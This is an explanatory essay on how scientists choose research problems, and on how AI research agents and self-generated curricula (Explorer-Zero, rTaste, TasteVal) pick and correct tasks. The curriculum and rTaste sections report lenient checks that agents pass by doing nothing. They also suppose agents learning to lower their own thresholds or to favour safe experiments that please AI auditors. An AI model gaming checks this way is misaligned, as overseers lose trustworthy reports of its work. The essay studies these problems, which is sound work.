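# How scientists learn to choose research problems, and what self-directed AI agents lack

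## What it means to choose a research problem

Problem choice is the decision about which research question to work on, continue or drop. A doctoral student makes it at the start of a thesis, and the head of a laboratory makes it with every grant application. Researchers also face it when a project goes badly enough for someone to ask whether to continue. Skill at the bench cannot make up for a bad choice, because even a careful experiment wastes months if nobody needs the answer.

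Research taste is the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, made before anyone knows how they will turn out. A student's choice of problem may not reflect their taste, because grant funding and luck also affect it. Writers define the term differently. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a test of AI systems that propose experiments, limits it to the judgement of questions and experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds what to read and which methods to try. Neel Nanda, who does and supervises research on the inner workings of neural networks, includes every open-ended decision in a project, down to which odd result deserves a second look, because he thinks getting better at one of these judgements often helps with the others. That may be true, but a wide definition also hides failures, since someone can become very good at designing experiments and stay poor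 at picking questions.

Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to explain how he kept his balance. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. Scientists have since written down some usable rules for choosing among ideas they already have, but these rules require judgements that nobody has written down how to make.

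### Three decisions

Picking a question, choosing the next experiment and deciding to stop all draw on the same knowledge of a field. These decisions differ in how much the researcher knows at the time and how soon the researcher gets an answer.

Researchers have the least information when they are choosing a problem. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Jonathan Cole interviewed eminent and ordinary scientists about how they made this choice. According to the summary in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012), the scientists considered a problem's importance, its difficulty, how their peers would respond to a solution, and how long results would take, then weighed all this against the competition. Most thought it a waste of time to work on a problem others were actively pursuing, unless it was extremely important and they expected to solve it first.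 The interviews record the reasons scientists give, but they cannot show that reasoning this way leads to better problems.

Many researchers also start with a problem their supervisor chose. Horlings and Gurney traced the lifetime publications of 43 condensed matter physicists and found that their doctoral work was usually in one problem area, often unrelated to any of their later work. As postdocs, they entered several areas and abandoned the ones that yielded little.

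Choosing the next experiment is a smaller decision, and the result can arrive within hours or days. Researchers often use the result of a small test to decide whether a direction is worth a full study. Kanke points out that such a test is useful only if its outcome is not obvious beforehand and the researcher's expectation is accurate enough to act on.

Choosing a problem also involves deciding when to stop working on one. Some projects are dead ends because they will not answer their question, or because the answer would not matter. But a good project can look like a dead end for months. Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, describes a phase he calls "the cloud", in which experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong. The researcher can no longer see how to get from the original question, A, to the expected answer, B. Sometimes a new problem, C, turns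 up during this phase. Alon advises switching to C if it is both more interesting and more feasible than B. On this view, deciding whether to stop involves comparing B with C as well as asking whether B is still possible.

### Feasibility and interest

That comparison uses feasibility and interest, the two dimensions on which Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, suggests scientists rate every candidate problem. Feasibility is how hard the problem is, measured for example by the expected time to finish, and it depends on the laboratory's skills and equipment. Interest is how much verifiable knowledge the project is expected to add. His rule for narrowing the list, taken from optimisation theory, is to discard any problem that is worse than another on both dimensions. The remaining problems form the Pareto front.

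In this invented example, a laboratory that studies a soil bacterium has four ideas for research problems, and its members score each from 0 to 10.

| Problem | Feasibility | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature survey: measure growth at six more temperatures | 9 | 2 |
| Drying gene: find the gene that lets the bacterium survive drying | 6 | 6 |
| Protein map: chart every contact between its proteins | 4 | 5 |
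| Drought recovery: explain how whole soil communities recover from drought | 2 | 9 |

The rule eliminates the protein map because the drying gene is both more feasible (6 against 4) and more interesting (6 against 5), which makes it the better choice however much the laboratory values either dimension. It eliminates none of the other three. Moving from the temperature survey to the drying gene gains four points of interest and loses three of feasibility, and moving from there to drought recovery gains three more points of interest and loses four more of feasibility. The rule doesn't determine whether those trades are worth making.

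The laboratory still has to decide how much each dimension counts. It can use a weighted average, with weight *w* on feasibility and 1 − *w* on interest. The temperature survey then scores 2 + 7*w*, the drying gene scores 6 whatever the weight, and drought recovery scores 9 − 7*w*. Drought recovery ranks first when *w* is below 3/7, the temperature survey when *w* is above 4/7, and the drying gene in between. Alon ties the weights to career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence, while a postdoc has little time and needs a problem that is both feasible and interesting. Someone starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that will divide into many smaller projects over ten years or more.

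Discarding problems requires only their order on each dimension, so the rule tolerates some errors. If the laboratory is too optimistic by the same amount about every problem, the order stays the same and the protein map is still discarded. An error about one problem does more harm. If the map's true interest had been 7, the laboratory would have discarded a candidate that belonged on the front, and it would probably never have found out. Errors about feasibility also tend to be optimistic. Alon warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard, and that those that look hard on paper are nearly impossible.

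Interest is the more contentious score because it is unclear whose interest should count. Alon thinks scientists listen too much to conferences and colleagues, and he suggests asking which problem one would work on if alone on earth. The scientists Zuckerman and Cole interviewed, by contrast, considered how their peers were likely to respond. A researcher who follows the crowd will do work that others would have done anyway, but if no community works on the problem, nobody will check the result or build on it.

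### Why the skill is hard to learn

According to Alon, scientists seldom discuss problem choice openly, and the profession expects them to be clever enough to work it out alone and by watching their teachers. He thinks this silence is harmful because people turn to substitutes, such as picking whatever will get into a valued journal. His own laboratory is an exception, and makes newcomers wait three months before committing to a problem. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) describes another exception, a framework and a course that the bioengineer Michael Fischbach developed with his mentor, Christopher Walsh.

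Nanda thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, much as a neural network learns from examples. But research supplies few examples. A typical project takes years, even when it looked like it would take months. Someone who finishes one every three years will see about a dozen outcomes in a 35-year career. Running several projects at once helps, but even fifty outcomes are few for learning something this complicated.

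Each of those results is also a poor guide to the choice behind it, since a project can succeed through good execution or luck. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and modelled the citations a paper gathers in ten years as a product, *Q* × *p*. The factor *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays fixed, while *p* is the potential of the particular project, which the model draws at random from the same distribution for everyone. The logarithms of *Q* and *p* are uncorrelated and have estimated variances of 0.21 and 0.93, so lasting differences between scientists account for a little under a fifth of the variance in log citations, and the rest varies from one paper to the next. It takes about 20 papers to estimate a scientist's *Q* with an error below 10%.

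The model's *p* and *Q* do not separate the choice of problem from its execution. Sinatra and colleagues calculate *Q* from the average of a scientist's (logged) citations, so consistently picking good problems would raise *Q* just as good laboratory technique would.

Their other main results count against the idea that taste keeps improving. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of publications. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of the career by no more than chance would explain. These scientists may have done most of their learning before or during their first few papers, or citations may be too crude a measure to register improvement. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, perhaps after a bad choice. Or many scientists may simply stop improving. The data cannot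 distinguish between these explanations.

The last obstacle is that nobody sees what the rejected problem would have yielded, and this would remain true even if projects were quick and luck played no part. The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, discuss the same difficulty in hiring, where an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. Take an advisor in a well-equipped laboratory where 70% of all plausible projects lead to a decent paper (again an invented figure). If the advisor picks by tossing a coin, 70% of the picks will succeed, and the record will look like good judgement. Putting the best students on the favoured project raises the figure further. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this kind of situation and found a wide range of conditions in which people learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and stay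 that way. As a remedy, decision theorists propose assessing how someone decided, regardless of the outcome. People find this very hard, partly because they can see the outcome but not the reasoning.

### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments over many steps. Such agents now do much of the coding and a growing share of the experiments at leading AI companies, but Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four such companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Some AI systems already choose what to practise on through a self-generated curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that the system invents and learns from. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in which a proposer invents tasks, a solver attempts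 them, and the proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver completes about half the time.

Agents can run experiments fast enough to find out how the options they rejected would have turned out, which is hard for people to do. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments in sets of five, forecast the results and rank the proposals. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes for each. Compared with a random pick, the agents' first choice more often matched the experiment that three AI auditors valued most. But there was no evidence that it did better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents knew that every experiment would be run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them, and the auditors were other language models.

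Zhong and colleagues tested something closer to picking a question. They gave language models the literature of four research areas through the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals agreed with the human papers on ideas only 18% as much as the human papers agreed with each other. The models matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches and research plans. This is some evidence that finding a direction and finding a way to pursue it are separate abilities, at least in these systems. Agreement with a community doesn't establish merit, because a whole field can follow a fashion. But in blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so most of these were probably not overlooked opportunities.

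### Four questions about a correction mechanism

A correction mechanism is anything that shows a researcher or agent that a choice was poor and changes their later choices. A referee's report that a scientist reads and forgets does not count, because it doesn't change later choices. Advisors, failed experiments, grant panels and training rewards can all be correction mechanisms, but they differ in four ways that affect what can be learned from them.

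- **Who judges?** If it is the chooser, the blind spots that led to the choice are likely to affect the verdict as well. An outside judge may see more, but may also have a stake in the answer, as an advisor does who needs the project for a grant.
- **When does the judgement come?** Before the work starts, criticism can save the whole cost of a bad project, but it rests on a forecast. Afterwards there are results to go on, though by then the time has gone and the chooser may not remember why the project looked good.
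- **Does it concern success or worth?** An experiment can show that the laboratory has found the drying gene. It cannot show that finding the gene was a better use of two years than studying drought recovery.
- **What does a bad choice cost the chooser?** A doctoral student can lose years to one, while a professor with six other projects may hardly notice. Some cost gives people a reason to change. A very high cost may teach them only to be careful, and a laboratory full of careful people will run a great many temperature surveys.

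## How a self-generated curriculum picks tasks and corrects itself

In a self-generated curriculum, an AI system gets feedback within minutes on whether a task it invented was a good choice. The solver attempts each of the proposer's tasks several times, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward depends partly on this rate, and training makes the proposer more likely to invent the kinds of task that earned a high reward. A training step in Liu and colleagues' Explorer-Zero takes about eight minutes on eight processors.

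Developers want self-generated curricula because people are slow at writing training tasks. Explorer-Zero trains in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications whose builders spent five months producing its data. A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the solver improves, because the solver learns nothing from a task it always completes.

### The loop in Explorer-Zero

The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same language model. In AppWorld, the proposer has up to 40 turns to look through a simulated person's accounts, declare a candidate task and carry it out. When it finishes, the system saves the state of the applications and uses that snapshot as the success check. In one example from late in training, the proposer logged in to a music account, looked through the owner's liked songs, created a playlist and added four songs to it. The task it submitted was to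 create a playlist with the same title and songs, which it had just shown to be possible.

A simple program then discards any task that lacks a written description, has duplicate subtasks (intermediate steps that the proposer can mark as it goes), or mentions an application in its description that doesn't appear in the proposer's own run. The proposer gets no reward for a discarded task, and the solver never trains on it. The share of tasks that passed rose from about 45% early in training to about 80% later.

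Next, the system resets the applications and gives the solver only the description. The solver makes eight attempts. A program called the verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded by comparing its final state with the snapshot.

The proposer receives up to 1 point for difficulty, with the maximum when the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, plus 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each application used. The bonuses can outweigh difficulty. A valid task that the solver fails all eight times scores 1.5 if it has three subtasks and two applications, while a task with the ideal solve rate, no subtasks and one application scores 1.3.

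The system trains the proposer against a frozen solver, then freezes the proposer and trains the solver, and runs this cycle four times. When the solver is training, it makes 16 new attempts at each task, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the solver learns nothing from that task. With a plain success-or-failure reward, a solver that succeeds 1% of the time would get 16 identical results about 85% of the time, and it would need 299 attempts to bring that below 5%. Explorer-Zero gives failed attempts partial credit for the subtasks they completed, so some failed attempts earn higher rewards than others.

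Liu and colleagues tested the trained solvers on human-written tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a text-based set of school science exercises. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Environment | Before training | Explorer-Zero | Trained on human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
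| ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| AppWorld (larger model) | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |

Self-invented tasks produced most of the improvement that human-written tasks did, and using both worked best. But the tests measure how well the solver completes tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the proposer chooses them.

### A proposer that never learns

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with a frozen proposer. The proposer also explores before writing a task, but it writes the success check as a program. It gives each task an example solution and three attempts that should fail. A checker runs all four and keeps the task only if the solution passes and the other three fail. If something goes wrong, the proposer receives the error message and can revise the task.

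This filter rejects most proposed tasks. When a small Llama model proposed them, 47.7% were kept if the check only had to run, 9.5% if the example solution also had to pass, and 5.2% if the failure cases also had to fail. Training on the remaining tasks raised the same model's average success rate in four tool-using environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring and judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%.

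Because the proposer is frozen, the filter removes bad tasks without improving the next batch, and nothing adjusts the tasks to the solver's current level. Liu and colleagues found that Explorer-Zero beat this method in all three of their environments, by 18.7 percentage points in ALFWorld. But Explorer-Zero also gives partial credit, so some of the gap may come from that rather than from having a proposer that learns.

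### The learnability score

A common way to score the difficulty of a task is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. *No Regrets* (2024), a study of how to select training levels for agents in simulated environments, calls this learnability. The factor *p* represents how likely the agent is to have a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* represents how much it could still improve. The score is also related to the training method above, which needs some attempts to be better than others. The chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen attempts succeeded is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or twice the learnability.

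Explorer-Zero uses a different formula, 1 − |2*p* − 1|, which also peaks at *p* = 0.5. With eight attempts, the two formulas give the following values.

| Successes | Solve rate *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) | Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
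| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Explorer-Zero's formula penalizes tasks away from the middle more than learnability does. A task with two successes gets 75% of the maximum learnability but only 50% of the maximum difficulty reward.

The zeros at the ends are well supported, because *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) shows that under two common training algorithms, a task with zero learnability contributes nothing to the model's update. The case for preferring a task that scores 0.25 to one that scores 0.19 is weaker, because the proofs that the highest score brings the largest expected improvement hold only in very simple learning settings.

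Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. A solver that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the task will then get the same score as an impossible one. The score is therefore most likely to miss hard tasks that the solver could eventually learn.

More attempts would fix that problem, but they would not make the score a measure of importance. Suppose an agent is working on the data of the soil laboratory from the earlier example, and the proposer invents two tasks. The first is to sort 300 sample names by their third letter, and the second is to find out whether the drying gene still appears to matter after excluding a contaminated batch. The solver succeeds in four of eight attempts at each, so both tasks have a learnability of 0.25 and earn Explorer-Zero's full difficulty reward of 1. The sorted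 list is of no use to anyone, but the second result could save the laboratory two years of work on the wrong gene. With 4,000 successes in 8,000 attempts at each task, the scores would still be equal, because the solve rate is the formula's only input.

This may not matter much for training, because pointless exercises can teach useful skills. Explorer-Zero's solver got better at human-written tasks partly by making playlists that nobody had asked for. But it matters when the task is the research itself, because training on this score alone would not teach a proposer to prefer the contaminated batch to the third letters.

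Developers can replace the solve rate with a more informative reward. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to invent and solve optimisation problems, such as planning production under limited resources. They rewarded the proposer for problems whose constraints share many variables, and based the target structure on problems of medium difficulty for the current solver. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. However, the new reward took knowledge of the field to design, and it still measures only whether a problem is a good exercise, so a factory scheduling problem can score well even if its solution is of no use to any factory.

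### When the tasks become too similar

Rewarding tasks that the solver solves about half the time gives the proposer no reason to vary them. Once it finds one kind of task that scores well, it can keep producing that kind. In a student project at Stanford, the solver practised an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a very small proposer chose how hard the problems should be. The proposer's reward was *p*(1 − *p*) plus a small bonus for variety. It settled on a single hard setting, and the solver's accuracy fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 40.5% at step 100. The same solver trained on a fixed, curated dataset reached 59.0%.

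Strengthening the variety bonus at least tenfold brought accuracy back to about 51%. Also drawing half of each training batch from the curated dataset raised it to about 58%. The main test had only 50 problems, so the difference between 58% and 59% is not meaningful, but the collapse and recovery are much larger. With both changes, the self-generated curriculum still did no better on average than the curated dataset it was meant to replace.

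Larger systems have the same weakness. *OpenSIR* (2025) trains a model on mathematics problems it invents, and normally includes a reward for diversity. Without this reward, the number of distinct concepts in the problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328, and the solver's average score dropped from 29.6 to 26.8 in mathematics and from 17.0 to 14.5 in general reasoning. Explorer-Zero became narrower despite its bonus for every application used. The share of its AppWorld tasks that involved several applications fell from 27% to 18% during training. However, the tasks also became deeper, with more steps that relied on earlier ones, so some of the narrowing may be a reasonable trade-off.

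Measures based on wording can miss the narrowing. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), they stayed flat throughout training because the proposer was rephrasing similar questions. Nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, so a fix that begins after the first round may come too late. The paper's fix, vocabulary dropout, randomly withholds parts of the proposer's vocabulary, and it increased cumulative diversity by about 35%.

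A curriculum can add variety and still keep its tasks suitably difficult. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that with its diversity methods, the current solver's success rate stayed near 50% while the tasks became harder. The first-round solver completed 55% of first-round tasks but only 41% of fifth-round tasks.

### Familiar tasks

Language models also start with a bias toward certain tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models that had not been through a self-play loop write 1,000 requests each. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without seed examples, the most varied model scored 12.0. Seeding with a whole set of human-written instructions raised the best score to 29.1, above the 20.0 of the human sample itself. Yu and colleagues expect a self-play loop to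 amplify the initial bias, with proposers favouring tidy tasks that resemble their original training data and neglecting rare, demanding ones.

When the proposer and the solver come from the same model, they have the same gaps. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that self-play often stalls near the limit of the shared model's knowledge. To keep the tasks varied and usable, its developers had to specify details such as the subject area and the number of tools. They suggest using a stronger outside model to diagnose persistent failures and supply the missing knowledge. Advisors do something similar for students.

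The gains can run out after a few rounds. In a related experiment by Yu and colleagues, two mathematics models learned from answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues suspect that labelling errors had accumulated.

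### Faulty checks

A wrong success check is worse than a dull task because it trains the solver to do the wrong thing. A researcher on the Self-Challenging project inspected attempts at tasks in a simulated online shop. Many of the early tasks were impossible, such as returning an order that did not exist. Requiring an example solution removed many of these but left checks that were too lenient, including some that passed when the agent had done nothing. Adding failure cases eliminated the false successes. Many false failures remained, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, the instruction might be to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which, so the solver could fail by returning the wrong one.

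Explorer-Zero's snapshots can be wrong too. In the playlist example, the proposer marked the subtask "create a playlist and add songs" as completed before adding any songs. The saved state was an empty playlist, so a solver could get credit for the subtask without adding any songs. Human-written checks have similar faults. Zhou and colleagues left out about 40% of the airline tasks in an existing benchmark because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

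Filtering out invalid tasks seems to be essential. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of filter and reward in a loop where the solver predicts what a short program will print. Without the filter, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the reward. It collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true answers but the solver's reward used only the solver's internal signals, so checking one role accurately does not replace checking both.

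### From exercises to research tasks

In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl (2026) applied the idea to machine learning research. They had GPT-5 list 1,000 topics, then describe a task for each and name a suitable dataset. For tasks that needed data, a program searched Hugging Face's public collection for the dataset and discarded the task if it found no match. GPT-5 then wrote the starting code and the scoring program, and a GPT-5 agent tried the task. If the code failed, GPT-5 had a limited number of attempts to fix it. About 500 tasks remained.

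GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. Cai and Behl kept about 34,000 attempts that included at least one valid submission and trained two smaller models to imitate them. They tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 machine learning tasks in which an agent tries to improve on a working solution. The combined score rose by 9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 12% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

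A later version of the paper averaged over three runs and reported gains of 5.7% and 9.1% for these sizes and 5.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters. The trained models also improved on a second benchmark with different code and scoring, which makes it less likely that they had only learned MLGym's format. Part of the gain seems to depend on the teacher. When a weaker open model supplied the attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 3.0% on average, but it did worse than before training in one of the three runs. Scores varied so much between runs that this smaller gain could be noise.

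This is a looser kind of curriculum than Explorer-Zero's. GPT-5 invents the tasks for the smaller models, but its choice of topics never changes in response to what they struggle with or learn from. The curriculum includes no tasks that GPT-5 cannot do, and the goal is always to beat the supplied baseline. The smaller models practise running experiments and fixing code, but not predicting experimental results or choosing an open-ended research question.

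Another approach is to borrow human judgement about what is worth doing. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 training and test tasks that a program generated from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to reproduce that figure. Someone thought each experiment worth running, and other researchers later paid attention to it. The project's researchers also chose the papers and inspected every task by hand. The agent works on research questions that people have already selected, but it sees none of the rejected ones, so it cannot learn what made the selected ones better.

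Generated research tasks may also be easier than real ones. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested the same nine agent set-ups on 37 tasks from experts and 47 that a program had generated from physics papers. The set-ups averaged 1.88 out of 4 on the experts' tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. The paper suggests that the generated tasks were narrower and needed fewer judgements that draw on knowledge of the field. If so, a curriculum of such tasks would give agents less practice in the judgements that make up research taste than the experts' tasks would.

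### An inventory of corrections

No single system has all of the corrections below. The first four operate automatically once training begins, and the others depend on people.

| Correction | What it can catch | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Validity filter | Malformed tasks | The rules |
| Solve rate | Tasks that are too easy or too hard | The formula that turns it into a reward |
| Verifier | Failed attempts | The environment, and sometimes the check itself |
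| Diversity reward | Repetition | The measure of variety and its weight |
| Seed data and curated datasets | Drift towards familiar tasks | The examples |
| Inspection by hand | Lenient checks and vague instructions | The judgement |
| Tests on human-written tasks | Practice that doesn't carry over | The tasks and the decision to change the system |

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that human intent still shapes such systems in general through objectives, initial data, tools, environments and independent audits, even when nobody reviews individual tasks. The automatic corrections check whether a task is valid, new and of the right difficulty, but not whether anyone needs the result. They can also miss a failure of the curriculum as a whole. The Stanford proposer kept choosing the same hard setting until training ended,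 and the student had to compare the solver with one trained on curated data, find the cause and change the reward.

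## Learning to choose from the results of one's own experiments

A solve rate measures how hard a task was for the solver. A researcher can learn more from the result of an experiment, because an unexpected result shows that some belief behind the choice of experiment was wrong. Scientists get this kind of correction from their first weeks in a laboratory. Research agents can get it within minutes, and they reproduce it more fully than any other kind of correction scientists get. How much it improves their choices depends on what they can learn from the results.

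### When experience produces sound intuition

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something from memory. It becomes a skill only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has enough practice and good feedback to learn them.

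Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, probably because the events are too complex for anyone to forecast. People can still learn when there is some uncertainty, as poker players do even though good bets often lose.

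Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Robin Hogarth, who worked with Einhorn on the hiring problem, called environments with such feedback "wicked" and those with accurate feedback "kind". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Seeing more patients would have made him more confident without improving his judgment.

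Kahneman and Klein do not discuss how scientists choose problems, but choosing an experiment seems to meet their conditions much better than choosing a research programme. A student in the soil laboratory who dries out a mutant bacterium learns within days whether it survives. A student who ran three small experiments a week for 45 weeks a year would have 675 results after five years of doctoral work, enough to learn which assays fail, which controls matter and which surprises turn out to be contamination. But the student never learns whether another experiment on the list would have been more informative.

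The head of the laboratory, choosing between the drying gene and drought recovery, can learn from only the dozen or so outcomes of a career, each partly due to execution and luck. The head must also forecast what the field will need when the answer arrives years later. The environment is also partly wicked, because an advisor who puts the best students on a favourite project helps make the prediction of its success come true, much as the physician did with his own predictions.

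A good record with experiments therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement about research programmes. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals' expertise is uneven in this way. Auditors, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less reliable on signs of fraud. People can't easily tell where their own skill ends, because a hunch that comes from skill feels the same as one that doesn't.

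### Forecasting and ranking one's own proposals

Kanke's rTaste test measures research agents' judgement before any results come in. Kanke used papers from August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for the agents to find and repeat. Each of the six models worked once alone and once as a team, with two instances drafting experiments, one criticising them and one making the final selection. For each experiment, the agent stated a hypothesis, a threshold (such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points between two methods) and the probability that the result would pass it. The agent then ranked its five proposals. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result.

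Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate (how often events occurred for the other six papers) | 0.240 |
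| A fresh copy of the agent's own model | 0.198 |
| The agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of all six models, given only the paper and the plans | 0.179 |

The agents could predict their results somewhat, with an error 20% lower than that of predicting the base rate. But the fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the five written plans, did about as well. The agents' error was lower than the copy's by 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.021). The agents had also read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments, but this did not measurably improve their forecasts.

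Human researchers usually hope to know more about an experiment than the plan states, and much of that extra knowledge would be tacit. These agents showed no sign of having such extra knowledge. Kanke points out that the design may explain part of this, because each plan had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out.

The rankings were weaker than the forecasts. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Its advantage over taking the experiment it had written first was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. In 47% of cases, the agent's first choice was the experiment it had written first. The agents tended to write the obvious ideas first. Lists of follow-ups that the models had drawn up from the paper alone included 61% of the experiments written first and 35% of those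 written fifth.

The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choice passed its threshold in 47% of cases and their last choice in 29%. The auditors, who had seen the results, gave higher ranks to experiments that passed, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. An agent trained to please them might therefore learn to propose safe experiments.

Learning from the thresholds alone would be worse, because the agents set them. On one paper, four of the set-ups tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three set-ups required a difference of 5 points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. More generally, among experiments that the auditors considered sound, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set strict tests and passed 25% of them,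 while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 52%. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. An agent that treated every miss as a bad choice would create a wicked learning environment for itself, because it would learn to lower its thresholds.

The auditors and a separate pair of novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way the reviewers did not consider obvious. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper on faster text generation, all eight set-ups of the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in its appendix. Working as a team added an average of 0.71 good experiments out of five, but the interval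 includes zero.

Two of the three auditors were among the models under test. Kanke had no human researchers do the same job, so nobody knows whether 38% is poor or close to what a good postdoc would manage. The agents made every forecast and ranking before the first experiment ran, so the test can show what taste they start with but not whether seeing results improves it. Kanke proposes a next study in which an agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments and could revise the plan after the first results.

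### Comparison with human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight machine learning problems in advance, in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, but lets the model being tested choose its experiments. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. Because the model never writes the code, the test separates its choice of experiments from its programming skill. The model can use 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours in total.

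Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 GPU hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

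The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval includes 1. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, and the difference is mostly salary. The best available model's multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models' speed at reaching good results has improved much faster than the quality of the results they can reach.

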